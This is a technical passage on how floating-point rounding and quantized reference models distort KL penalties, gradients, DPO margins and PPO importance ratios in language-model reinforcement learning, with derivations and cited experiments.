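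The errors may not have mean zero, because each model's probabilities must sum to one. Suppose the sampler, the trainer and the reference model all have the same weights and differ only by rounding. On tokens that the sampler draws, the trainer's log-probabilities are lower than the sampler's by $s^2/2$ on average, where $s$ is the typical size of the difference. The same applies to the reference model. If both have errors of the same size, the two shifts cancel in $x$ and $k_1$ averages zero. The average is positive if the reference model has the larger errors and negative if the policy does. The reference model's errors can be larger if, for example, it is stored in a coarser format than the policy.

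The derivation of $k_3$ also assumes that the tokens come from the distribution whose log-probabilities enter the formula. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, if the tokens come from any other source, the result is still a non-negative measure of difference but no longer estimates either KL divergence. A system that samples with one program and computes log-probabilities with another violates this assumption at every step, though only slightly while the two programs agree closely.

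Rounding can also make a model's stored probabilities sum to slightly more or less than one. The average of $k_3$ then equals what *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls the unnormalized KL divergence, which is the usual KL formula plus the reference model's total probability minus the trained model's. This makes $k_3$ more robust than $k_1$. If every reference probability is 0.1% too high, $k_1$ falls by 0.001 per token and can average below zero, but the extra term in $k_3$ offsets almost all of that error.

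Large errors are a greater danger to $k_3$. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the policy's computed probability is 0.01, the ratio is 40 and

$$k_3=40-1-\ln 40\approx35.3.$$

For the same token, $k_1$ is −3.7 and $k_2$ is 6.8. The LongCat team saw gaps of this size between its sampler and its policy during training. One token with such an error in $x$ adds as much to the penalty as 28,000 tokens with the ordinary error of 0.05. An error in the other direction, with a ratio of 1/40, adds only 2.7.

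### Measuring the errors in PyTorch

Yang and colleagues tested how accurately PyTorch, the library behind most language-model training, computes KL divergences. They tested its formulas for 18 families of distributions, such as the normal and the categorical, on 7.5 million pairs of distributions. They also tested `F.kl_div`, the loss function that compares two full vectors of probabilities, on 0.94 million batches. The true divergences ranged from $10^{-15}$ to 1. They computed the reference values with interval arithmetic, which encloses the exact answer between two bounds.

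When the true divergence was between 0.1 and 1, only 0.1% of FP32 results for ordinary parameters were off by 1% or more. That share rose to 86% near $10^{-7}$, and below about $10^{-9}$ nearly 30% of results were negative. FP16 results followed the same pattern at divergences about 10,000 times larger. The test set deliberately contains many tiny divergences, so these percentages don't measure how often such errors occur in training.

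PyTorch users have reported negative KL values since 2019, and the usual advice is to clamp them to zero. In one report the true divergence was $4.1\times10^{-6}$ and the FP16 result was $-8.8\times10^{-4}$. As Yang and colleagues point out, clamping sets the value and its gradient to zero and leaves wrong positive values unchanged. It also raises the average, because it removes errors in only one direction. Clamping $k_1$ token by token would be worse, because its negative values belong in the average. In Schulman's first test, clamped $k_1$ values would average more than eight times the true divergence.

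For language models, it is important to distinguish errors in the KL function's arithmetic from errors caused by rounding its inputs. Yang and colleagues used FP16 to compare Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with an 8-bit copy of itself. `F.kl_div` understated the mean divergence by 19% and gave a negative value for 30% of the tokens. When they replaced it with a function that rounds correctly for the inputs it receives, the mean was 16.5% too high, and the divergences for 98.8% of the tokens were still off by 1% or more, because the FP16 probabilities had already lost the information.

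Their solution starts from the logits. If two models give token $v$ the probabilities $a_v$ and $b_v$, and $w_v=\log(a_v/b_v)$ comes directly from the differences between their logits, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)=\sum_v b_v\left[w_v\,e^{w_v}-\mathrm{expm1}(w_v)\right].$$

This uses the same idea as $k_3$. The added terms sum to zero over the vocabulary. They make every bracket non-negative and about $w_v^2/2$ for small $w_v$, so no large terms need to cancel between tokens. The program evaluates small brackets with a series. The result matched the reference value on every token but took 3 to 22 times as much GPU time as the ordinary call.

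In another experiment, closer to reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues ran the same Qwen weights on 2,048 positions of text, once in a full forward pass, as a trainer does, and once token by token with a KV cache, as a sampler does.

| Model format | True KL between the two runs | Top token differs | Error of `F.kl_div` in that format | Arithmetic error of sampled $k_3$ in FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
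| FP32 | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00% | −2,304% | −1,761% |
| FP16 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.34% | −684% | 0.0% |
| BF16 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.90% | −19% | 0.0% |

The "true KL" in the table is the exact divergence between the two runs' logits. Since the weights are identical, all of it comes from rounding. In BF16 it is 0.0011 per token, which implies a typical log-probability difference of about 0.047, so the 0.05 in the example above is realistic for BF16. Switching to a different attention implementation in BF16 raised the divergence to 0.039 per token, or 39 nats over 1,000 tokens.

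The last column applies to most reinforcement-learning systems. The frameworks that Yang and colleagues inspected, including verl and OpenRLHF, use sampled estimators on FP32 log-probabilities. With these inputs, arithmetic error makes $k_3$ inaccurate only when the whole model also runs in FP32, where the divergence is too small to matter. In a separate test with true divergences between 0.001 and 0.014, the batch averages of the sampled estimators were within 0.0008% of the exact-arithmetic values. Cancellation in $k_3$ therefore has little effect on these frameworks, but the error in the log-probabilities remains. The experiment compared two modes of a single framework, and a separate sampler and trainer could differ by more.

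### A gradient that should be zero

An error in the KL value doesn't harm training if the gradient is right, but the gradient also has a cancellation problem. For the full-vocabulary loss $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)$, where $b$ is the model in training, the gradient with respect to the logit of token $v$ is $b_v-a_v$. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show that standard code computes the two probabilities by slightly different sequences of operations, so the difference is not exactly zero even when the two models have identical logits. They call this softmax cancellation.

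In one of their examples, two sets of three logits differ by $10^{-7}$ in two places. The FP32 gradient is too small by a factor of nearly three for the second token and has the wrong sign for the third. They fix this by computing the difference as a product in which one factor is expm1 of a log-ratio, so equal logits give a gradient of exactly zero.

Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so even a gradient this tiny, produced by rounding noise, can move the weights nearly as far as a real one would. Barron and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a teacher whose weights it already had, so the correct update was zero. In BF16 the spurious gradient was around $10^{-3}$, and the student drifted away from the teacher and lost accuracy. In FP32 it was around $10^{-8}$, and the divergence rose briefly and then settled near $10^{-6}$. With the fix, the student did not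 drift from the teacher in any format.

Yang and colleagues found the same drift in a larger experiment of 2,880 runs, using a two-layer network with up to 151,936 output tokens. With PyTorch's own losses the student moved in all 2,160 runs, and with the logit-based loss it moved in none of the other 720. For the largest vocabulary, the share of inputs on which student and teacher disagreed about the top token after 300 steps was as follows (medians over 10 seeds):

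| Format of the loss | Adam, learning rate 0.0001 | Adam, learning rate 0.01 | SGD, learning rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.8% | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| FP16 | 6.2% | 97.4% | 2.1% |
| BF16 | 1.5% | 46.1% | 0.1% |

The parameters barely moved under SGD (stochastic gradient descent), which scales its step with the gradient. The 97% figure required a learning rate about 10,000 times those common in reinforcement learning of language models. But the effect also appeared in an actual language model at a modest learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. A Qwen2.5-1.5B student began as an exact copy of its teacher, but after 320 steps the divergence was about 0.10 and the student's top token differed from the teacher's at 13% of positions.

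When the student started as a slightly different 8-bit or 4-bit copy of the teacher, the choice of loss changed the final divergence by 1.4% and 0.3%, less than the variation between seeds. Yang and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters (small add-on weights) on a task loss plus a KL penalty toward the base model, the setting most like KL-regularized fine-tuning, and again found no difference beyond the variation between seeds. Their explanation is that the spurious gradient has a fixed size, so the true gradient far exceeds it as soon as the models differ or another loss is also changing the weights. Barron and colleagues likewise write that such small gaps between student and teacher are uncommon in large-scale training.

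Another reason not to expect this drift from a GRPO-style penalty is that the gradient of the sampled $k_3$ is $(1-r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t)$, in which the single scalar $1-r$ multiplies the whole gradient of the log-probability. If the same program computes both log-probabilities in the same way at identical weights, $r$ is exactly 1 and the gradient is exactly zero. The penalty can move the policy only if the two log-probabilities differ.

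### Estimators in the reward and in the loss

An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. Changing the weights changes both the value of the estimate on a given response and the probability of sampling that response, so the gradient of an average estimate $k$ has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k\,\nabla\log\pi(y)].$$

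Putting the estimator in the loss gives only the first part of the gradient, because automatic differentiation does not pass through the sampling step, while subtracting it from the reward gives only the second. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) derive the gradient that remains in each case and train models with it.

For $k_1$, the first part is the average of $\nabla\log\pi$, which is zero. $k_1$ therefore gives the correct gradient when used in the reward, but in the loss it adds only noise and no penalty on average. For $k_3$, both parts contribute to the gradient, so using it only in the reward or only in the loss gives a biased gradient. In the loss, $k_3$ gives the gradient of the reversed divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ at each token, given the text the policy wrote before it.

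With $k_2$ in the loss, the gradient is $-x\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t)$. *KDRL* (2025) points out that $k_2$ has a biased value but an unbiased gradient, while $k_3$ has an unbiased value but a biased gradient. When applied token by token, $k_2$ accounts for each token's own divergence but not for the token's effect on the divergence of later tokens. Using $k_1$ in the reward includes that effect.

| Estimator and place | Factor in front of $\nabla\log\pi$ | Average gradient | Training in Shah and colleagues' on-policy runs |
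|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | $-x$, summed over the response | Correct | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | $1$ | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| $k_2$ in the loss | $-x$ | Correct for each token separately | Not tested |
| $k_3$ in the reward | $e^x-1-x$, summed over the response | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$ in the loss | $1-e^x$ | That of the reversed divergence, per token | Stable |

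Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. Of the two stable settings, $k_1$ in the reward outperformed $k_3$ in the loss. For Qwen at $\beta=0.05$, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions; for Llama, it was 16% and 4%. In asynchronous runs, where the sampler uses older weights, both settings also stabilized training that was unstable without a penalty.

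These experiments did not vary precision, but they are useful for diagnosing precision problems because a wrongly placed estimator can produce symptoms that look numerical. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which studies models that refine many tokens at once, describes a run with $k_1$ in the loss. The KL estimate fell sharply below zero and the gradient norm kept growing because the run had no effective KL penalty. The paper also found training unstable with $k_3$ in the loss and stable with $k_2$.

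Errors in the log-probabilities affect these gradients unequally. With *DeepSeekMath*'s $\beta$ of 0.04, an ordinary error of 0.05 changes the product of $\beta$ and either factor, $-x$ or $1-e^x$, by about 0.002, which is tiny compared with an advantage near 1. But a token with a ratio of 40 has a factor of −39 under $k_3$ in the loss. Multiplied by $\beta$, this has a magnitude of 1.56, as large as a typical advantage. Under $k_2$ the factor is −3.7 and the magnitude of the product is 0.15.

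### The importance-weighted estimate in DeepSeek-V3.2

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, identifies this factor as a source of instability. When the policy gives a sampled token a much lower probability than the reference model does, the gradient of $k_3$ pushes that probability up with a weight that has no upper limit. The report's remedy is to multiply $k_3$ by PPO's importance ratio, $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(y_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)$:

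$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_t=\rho_t\,(r_t-1-\log r_t).$$

The ratio corrects the average for the fact that the tokens came from the old policy. It also changes the gradient, because $\rho_t$ depends on the weights too, with $\nabla\rho_t=\rho_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. The product rule gives

$$\nabla\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_t=\rho_t\left[(r_t-1-\log r_t)+(1-r_t)\right]\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t)=-\rho_t\log r_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t).$$

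The term $r_t$ cancels and leaves only its logarithm, so the correction matters even on the first update of a batch, when $\rho_t$ equals 1. On that update, a token with $r_t = 40$ gets a factor of −3.7 instead of −39. If the policy's probability for the token has fallen from 0.4 to 0.01 since sampling, $\rho_t$ is 0.025 and the factor shrinks to −0.09.

This may also explain why plain $k_3$ in the loss was stable for Shah and colleagues. In their on-policy runs, the policy rarely sampled tokens to which it assigned low probability, so large factors were rare. Large factors become more common when an older policy or a faulty sampler overestimates the probability of such tokens.

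The weighted estimate gives an unbiased gradient for each token's divergence, given the text before it. As Shah and colleagues note, a correct gradient for whole responses would also need whole-response importance ratios, which vary too much to be practical when responses are long. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a simpler variant, "k3+", that has the value of $k_3$ but the gradient of $k_2$. This gradient matches DeepSeek's when $\rho_t=1$, but it omits the ratio, so it becomes biased once the policy has moved away from the one that generated the responses.

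## A reference model held in lower precision than the policy

The reference model is a natural candidate for lower precision because it only computes log-probabilities and needs no gradients. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take 14 GB in BF16, 7 GB at 8 bits each and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. But rounding weights to 8 or 4 bits, called quantization, changes the model's probabilities. The KL penalty is computed against the quantized model, so it keeps the policy close to that model rather than the original.

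### How the error moves the optimum

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the intended reference model and $\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the one that the program actually uses. Their log-probabilities for a response differ by an error $e(y)$:

$$\log\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+e(y).$$

Substituting this into the objective $J$ gives

$$\tilde J(\pi)=J(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[e(y)\right].$$

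Using the wrong reference is therefore equivalent to using the right one and adding $\beta e(y)$ to the reward. The new optimum is

$$\tilde\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{\,e(y)},$$

which is the quantized reference reweighted by the exponentiated reward. The penalty pulls the policy toward responses that quantization made more likely. Only differences between responses matter. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so an error shared by every response to a prompt would have no effect.

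The last factor does not contain $\beta$, so an error that favors one response over another by 2 nats changes their relative probability by a factor of $e^2\approx7.4$ at any $\beta$. But the reward offsets less of the error when $\beta$ is larger, so runs with a strong penalty are more exposed to a bad reference. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the intended reference, their rewards are 1 and 0, and the error favors the worse one by 2 nats. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy still produces the better response about 3,000 times as often as the worse one, instead of 22,000 times. At $\beta=1$, the ratio falls from 2.7 to 0.37, making the worse response more likely.

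These formulas describe the exact optimum. Real runs stop short of it, so the formulas show which way the policy is pulled but not how far it will move.

### Systematic error and noise

If the errors on different tokens are independent and have mean zero and standard deviation $s$, their sum over $n$ tokens has standard deviation $s\sqrt n$. With $s=0.05$ nats and 500 tokens, that is about 1.1 nats. A systematic error grows in proportion to $n$ instead, so a bias of 0.005 nats per token, a tenth of $s$, adds up to 2.5 nats over the same response.

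Noise also does less harm during reinforcement learning, because every batch contains new responses. Errors unrelated to the text push the weights in different directions and largely cancel over many responses. But if quantization makes the reference assign lower probability to one language or style of answer, the error pushes the same way every time, and the policy can learn to avoid that language or style. The rounded weights of a frozen reference never change, so recomputing its log-probabilities does not remove this part of the error.

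Quantization can shift a model's preferences without obvious damage to its text. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) examined models that had acquired a preference subliminally, from training data that did not express it. Quantizing them to 8 bits changed nothing. At 4 bits the preference shifted while the text stayed fluent, at 3 bits the base model's own answers got worse, and at 2 bits the model broke down. If a model shifted in this way were used as the reference, the KL penalty would pull the policy toward the shifted preference. This is an inference, because the experiment covered only the quantized models, not policies trained against them.

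A quantized reference also assigns text sampled from the BF16 reference a log-probability that is lower on average by the KL divergence between the two models. A policy that starts as the BF16 reference therefore incurs an average penalty from the first step, and the penalty is larger for longer responses. If the divergence is 0.002 nats per token, an extra 500 tokens add 1 nat on average, which lowers the reward by 0.1 at $\beta=0.1$. This pressure toward short responses should fade as the policy approaches the quantized model.

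### A fixed offset in each DPO pair

DPO subtracts the reference's log-probabilities for two responses, so the error enters the margin as a difference:

$$\tilde m=m-\beta\Delta,\qquad \Delta=e(y_w)-e(y_l).$$

When the quantized reference overestimates the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, $\Delta$ is positive and the policy appears to rank the pair worse than it does. The gradient for the pair is the gradient of $\log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l)$ multiplied by $\beta\,\sigma(-\tilde m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the DPO loss. The following values are for $\beta=0.1$ and a policy that starts as a copy of the intended reference.

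| Error difference $\Delta$ | Starting margin | Starting loss | Starting weight $\sigma(-\tilde m)$ | Change in the policy's log-ratio needed to reach a loss of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 nats | −0.2 | 0.798 | 0.55 | 12.5 nats |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 10.5 nats |
| −2 nats | +0.2 | 0.598 | 0.45 | 8.5 nats |

The error cannot reverse the direction of a pair's gradient, because $\sigma(-\tilde m)$ is always positive. At the start of training, it changes the gradient's size by only 10%. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the extra reward $\beta e(y)$ can change the sign of a small advantage, so that training lowers the probability of a response it would otherwise have raised.

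Small errors on individual tokens can add up to an offset of 2 nats. If each response has 500 tokens with independent errors of 0.05 nats, $\Delta$ has a standard deviation of about 1.6 nats.

The offset affects the final policy more than the first step. If people prefer $y_w$ in a fraction $p$ of comparisons, the loss for the pair is lowest when $\sigma(\tilde m)=p$. An error of $\Delta$ therefore shifts the final policy's log-ratio $\log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l)$ by $\Delta$, as it does in the RLHF optimum.

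This can change which response the policy favors if the pair was close to a tie. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the optimal log-ratio as the reference's log-ratio plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. The optimal policy favors the preferred response only if this sum is positive. With a reward difference of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the reward contributes 10 nats. If the intended reference favors the rejected response by 9 nats, the optimal policy favors the preferred one by 1 nat. With $\Delta=-2$, the quantized reference favors the rejected response by 11 nats, so the optimal policy favors it by 1 nat. The change would not show up in the training loss, because DPO's loss measures improvement over the reference. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also show that a policy can lower the loss on a pair and still prefer the rejected response.

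A much larger offset could stop a pair from contributing to training. In *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho treats the reference's log-ratio as a margin and considers a version of DPO with a hinge loss, which is zero once the margin is wide enough. A pair that starts with such a margin contributes almost nothing to training. In the usual hinge version, the required margin is $1/\beta$, or 10 nats at $\beta=0.1$, so an offset of 2 nats would not be enough by itself.

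### Why stored reference values do not average out

DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so a program can compute all the reference log-probabilities before training and then remove the reference model from memory. TRL, Hugging Face's fine-tuning library, offers this as an option. According to its *DPO Trainer* documentation, users can also choose a larger batch size for this step than for training. The batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, so the stored log-probabilities may differ slightly from those the same model would produce during training.

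A stored reference value has a fixed error, so the loss contains the same $\beta\Delta$ each time the pair returns. Recomputing the reference in different batches would give a different rounding error on each pass, and these errors would partly average out. But TRL trains for three epochs by default, so even fully independent errors would shrink only by a factor of $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7. Neither storing nor recomputing the reference averages out the error from quantized weights, which is the same on every pass.

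Errors in different pairs can still cancel because all pairs update the same weights. With thousands of pairs, the policy cannot easily fit offsets unrelated to the text unless it trains long enough to memorize individual pairs. Stored noise should therefore be a smaller problem than quantization error that correlates with the content or length of the responses.

For DPO, precomputing the reference log-probabilities also removes the main reason to quantize the reference. A program can run the BF16 reference once, store one log-probability per response and then use all the memory for the policy. Reinforcement learning can't do this because the sampler generates the responses during training.

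### Four ways to supply the reference

Common arrangements differ in the initial value of the log-ratio and in which model the KL penalty pulls the policy toward. The entries follow from the formulas above.

| Arrangement | Log-ratio before training | Model that anchors the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized reference beside a BF16 policy | $-e(y)$ | The quantized model |
| One quantized base, with the adapter switched off for the reference | Zero | The quantized base |
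| Stored BF16 values, computed with other GPU code or batch shapes | Small rounding errors | The BF16 model, with a fixed error per response |
| Adapter merged into a quantized base, then a new adapter | Zero | The merged model after rounding |

Hugging Face's *Training customization* gives an example in which the user loads the reference model in 8-bit and passes it to the DPO trainer to save memory. If the policy is in BF16, the log-ratio includes the whole quantization error.

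A milder mismatch can arise by accident. Hugging Face explains that TRL's trainer loads a model in FP32 when the user gives only its name, whereas the ordinary loading function, since version 5 of the Transformers library, uses the format in the model's configuration. For many models that format is BF16, so a user who loads the reference separately may pair an FP32 policy with a BF16 reference. Because the trainer uses BF16 mixed precision by default, most matrix products should still round the same way at the start of training, and the gap should be much smaller than with 4-bit weights.

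The adapter arrangement avoids a second model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two small matrices $A$ and $B$, so the layer uses $W+BA$. In QLoRA, the frozen $W$ is quantized. According to verl's *RL(HF) algorithms with LoRA Support*, $B$ starts at zero by default, so the adapter initially changes nothing. To get the reference log-probabilities, the program runs the same model without the adapter. verl-omni's *Config Explanation* describes this method for a related training framework. TRL also supports a single base with several adapters for PPO, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

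Because the policy and the reference share the same quantized base, both log-probabilities include its rounding errors, and the log-ratio measures only what the adapter has changed. The KL penalty still pulls the policy toward the quantized model, so in exact arithmetic the optimum is the quantized base reweighted by the reward, as it would be with a separate quantized reference. Adding the trained adapter to the original BF16 weights produces a different model from the one evaluated during training.

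Several DPO experiments use a quantized base model. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) trained FP16 adapters on an 8-bit, 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which fit on one 40 GB GPU, and let TRL create the frozen reference. *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained adapters on a 4-bit model and used the same structure for the reference.

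Switching off the adapter gives the wrong reference if the policy starts with an adapter that already contains earlier fine-tuning. The policy is then compared with the model from before that fine-tuning, and the difference between them can be far larger than any rounding error. By default, AgileRL's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* instead keeps a second adapter for the reference, which is a frozen copy of the adapter being trained.

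Stored reference values also make it possible to train a quantized policy against an unquantized reference. The policy's log-ratio then starts at $+e(y)$. This keeps the intended anchor, but the penalty pulls the adapter toward undoing the quantization errors, so some of the training goes into repairing the base model. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) computed all reference values offline because each example may need several reference models, and then trained a 4-bit Qwen2.5-0.5B with LoRA.

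Merging is most likely to cause trouble when someone has fine-tuned a quantized model with one adapter and wants to run DPO with another. Adding the first adapter to the base gives a single set of weights, on which the new adapter can start from zero. But if the program stores the merged weights in 4 bits, it has to round them again. If the weights in a group range from −0.05 to 0.05, sixteen evenly spaced values are about 0.0067 apart. The base weights already lie on these values, so rounding removes any change smaller than about 0.0033 unless the scale also changes. BF16 preserves changes as small as about 0.00003 to a weight near 0.01.

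In a small test on longform.social, an adapter changed the model's output on all three prompts, but merging it directly into the 4-bit base did not reproduce any of those outputs. The merged model behaved like the base without the adapter on one prompt, and its answers on the other two differed from both the base's and the unmerged adapter's. Three prompts are too few to estimate how often this happens. Merging in BF16 is also inexact. A user in the Hugging Face forum thread *Model merging leads to different output* merged an FP32 adapter into a BF16 model and found only about 10% of the final activations unchanged.

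An older version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page recommended converting the 4-bit base back to a larger format before merging. The user must then either keep the larger model in memory or quantize it again. As an alternative, the page suggested loading the first adapter twice on the same quantized base, training one copy and keeping the other as the reference. This needs no merge and adds only one extra adapter to memory. The current documentation leaves out this discussion and makes the initial policy the default reference.

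None of these works trains the same policy against both a BF16 and a quantized reference while holding everything else fixed. The shifts in the optimum and in the DPO margin have therefore only been derived mathematically, and their size in a trained model is unknown. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* and the other DPO experiments use quantized bases but do not show how much quantization degraded the results.

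### Checking the first batch

If the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference, every log-ratio should be zero before the first update. A nonzero KL estimate or DPO margin at that point means the two models or their computations differ.

The average DPO loss is a weak test for this mismatch. If half the pairs have the +2-nat error from the table and half the −2-nat error, their average loss is 0.698, hardly above the correct 0.693, and their average margin is zero. The spread of margins across pairs is more informative. So is the accuracy that TRL logs, which Hugging Face defines as the share of pairs whose preferred response has the higher implicit reward. This accuracy is 0% if all margins are exactly zero, whereas random rounding errors would put it near 50%. TRL averages its metrics over ten steps by default, so a user has to log the first step separately.

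In PPO, TRL records the average divergence between the policy and the reference as `objective/kl`, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. Positive and negative log-ratios can cancel in this average, so the mean absolute log-ratio on the first batch is a better check for a precision mismatch.

The size of the starting KL can help identify the cause. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls* applies the same test to the trainer and sampler in diffusion models. Before any update, the KL estimate was about 0.000001 when the trainer computed both sets of log-probabilities, and 0.000033 when one set came from the sampler, whose attention code differs. Storing intermediate results in BF16 raised it further, to 0.000036. A bug in the position encodings also raised the starting KL, so a nonzero value does not prove that there is a rounding problem. These numbers do not carry over to language models,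 but the method does. One can measure the KL on the first batch with the reference in the policy's format, then change one thing at a time.

An initial log-ratio of zero does not prove that the reference is correct. With an adapter on a quantized base, the log-ratio starts at zero whether or not quantization has changed the base. If a merge erased part of the earlier fine-tuning, the policy and reference have both lost it, and the log-ratio is again zero. Detecting these errors requires running the intended BF16 model and the actual reference on the same responses and comparing their log-probabilities. For DPO, the difference between the errors on the preferred and rejected responses is what matters, especially if it has the same sign in most pairs or grows with response length.

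## Importance ratios when two engines supply the probabilities

PPO and GRPO divide the current policy's probability for each sampled token by the old policy's, which can come from either the trainer or the sampler. In recomputation, the trainer runs the finished responses through the model and stores its own log-probabilities before it updates the weights. In bypass, the trainer skips this pass and uses the log-probabilities that the sampler recorded during generation. The training framework verl offers both and calls recomputation "decoupled mode".

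The main attraction of bypass is speed. It skips recomputation, which typically takes about 20% of each training step for diffusion models, according to verl-omni's *Rollout Correction for Diffusion Training (Experimental)*. But using the sampler's probabilities brings the numerical discrepancy between the two engines into the ratio.

### Two factors in one ratio

Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, write the full ratio between the current trainer and the sampler as a product of the update ratio and the mismatch ratio:

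$$\frac{p_\theta}{q_{\text{old}}}=\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q_{\text{old}}}.$$

In logarithms, the product becomes a sum, which Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use to separate policy lag from numerical discrepancy:

$$\log p_\theta-\log q_{\text{old}}=\underbrace{(\log p_\theta-\log p_{\text{old}})}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{(\log p_{\text{old}}-\log q_{\text{old}})}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}.$$

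The split is exact because $\log p_{\text{old}}$ cancels. With recomputation, the PPO clip tests only the update ratio. With bypass, it tests the product.

In the earlier example, the sampler gave the word "that" a probability of 50% and the trainer gave it 44% at the same weights. With $\epsilon=0.2$ and recomputation, the clip lets training move the trainer's probability down to 35% or up to 53%. With bypass, the limits are 40% and 60%, so the token loses its gradient after a relative decrease of only 9% if its advantage is negative, but after a relative increase of 36% if its advantage is positive.

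If the mismatch ratio is $m$, bypass clips the update ratio at $0.8/m$ and $1.2/m$ instead of at 0.8 and 1.2. When $m$ is above 1.2, the upper limit is below 1, so a token with a positive advantage gets no gradient even before the first update. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage when $m$ is below 0.8. Hugging Face calls this phantom clipping. False clipping, the term used below, means that the clip removes a token's gradient because of numerical discrepancy, although the policy has hardly changed.

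### The weight and the clip

Recomputation avoids false clipping on the first update, when the ratio is exactly 1 if the trainer repeats the same calculation. But the tokens came from the sampler, and a ratio of 1 does nothing to correct for that. At identical weights, the gradient that the trainer should follow is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[A\,\nabla\log p(y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,A\,\nabla\log p(y)\right],$$

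and recomputation leaves out the factor $p/q$. Bypass includes it, because differentiating the PPO ratio produces $\rho\,\nabla\log p$ and $\rho$ equals $p/q$ on the first update. Recomputation therefore clips on the right quantity but gives tokens the wrong weight, while bypass gives unclipped tokens the right weight but clips on the wrong quantity. verl accordingly pairs recomputation with a separate correction for the mismatch ratio.

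*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* measured the error from leaving out $p/q$, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an FP32 trainer and a made-up advantage for each token. The gradient with respect to the logits was off by about 0.4% with an FP16 sampler, 3% with a BF16 sampler and 11% with 8-bit weights. These figures are for a single update and do not show how the errors add up over thousands of updates.

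The clip also does little to correct for the discrepancy under recomputation. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on the number puzzle Countdown with an 8-bit sampler and measured how far the result was from models trained on-policy. They expressed this distance as a multiple of the noise floor, the KL divergence between two independent on-policy runs. After 40 steps, the distance was 14 times the noise floor for PPO with recomputation and 13 times for a plain policy gradient with no correction.

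### When the trainer no longer has the old weights

Recomputing the old log-probabilities requires the weights that generated the tokens. A synchronous system still has them when the responses arrive. In an asynchronous system, the trainer may have updated the weights by then, and a long response can contain tokens from several versions. Guan and colleagues describe three exact solutions. The system can save old weights and reload them, keep a second model dedicated to computing old log-probabilities, or interrupt generation before each weight update to score the unfinished responses. These solutions require extra memory, hardware or waiting time, so many systems use a different denominator in the importance ratio.

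| Denominator of the PPO ratio | Logarithm of the ratio that the clip tests | Ratio on the first update of a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer at the sampler's weights | Policy lag | 1 only if the weights have not changed |
| Trainer just before the batch | Change within the batch | 1 |
| Sampler's recorded value | Policy lag plus numerical discrepancy | The mismatch ratio, times any earlier policy change |

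In a synchronous system, the first two rows are the same. In an asynchronous one, the second row leaves out both the numerical discrepancy and the policy lag that built up before the batch, so the clip cannot limit the total distance from the sampler. Li and colleagues tested the second row's denominator with a sampler that kept its initial weights for all 40 steps. PPO's final distance from on-policy training was 699 times the noise floor, no better than the 534 times without the clip.

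Another workaround is to estimate the missing value by interpolating between the sampler's log-probability and the current trainer's. Guan and colleagues prove that this only moves the clip's limits. If the interpolated value gives the sampler a weight of $a$, then

$$\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{interp}}}=\left(\frac{p_\theta}{q_{\text{old}}}\right)^{a}.$$

With $a=0.5$, clipping the left side at 0.8 and 1.2 is the same as clipping the full ratio at 0.64 and 1.44. Clipping then affects fewer tokens, but the ratio still mixes rounding errors with real policy changes.

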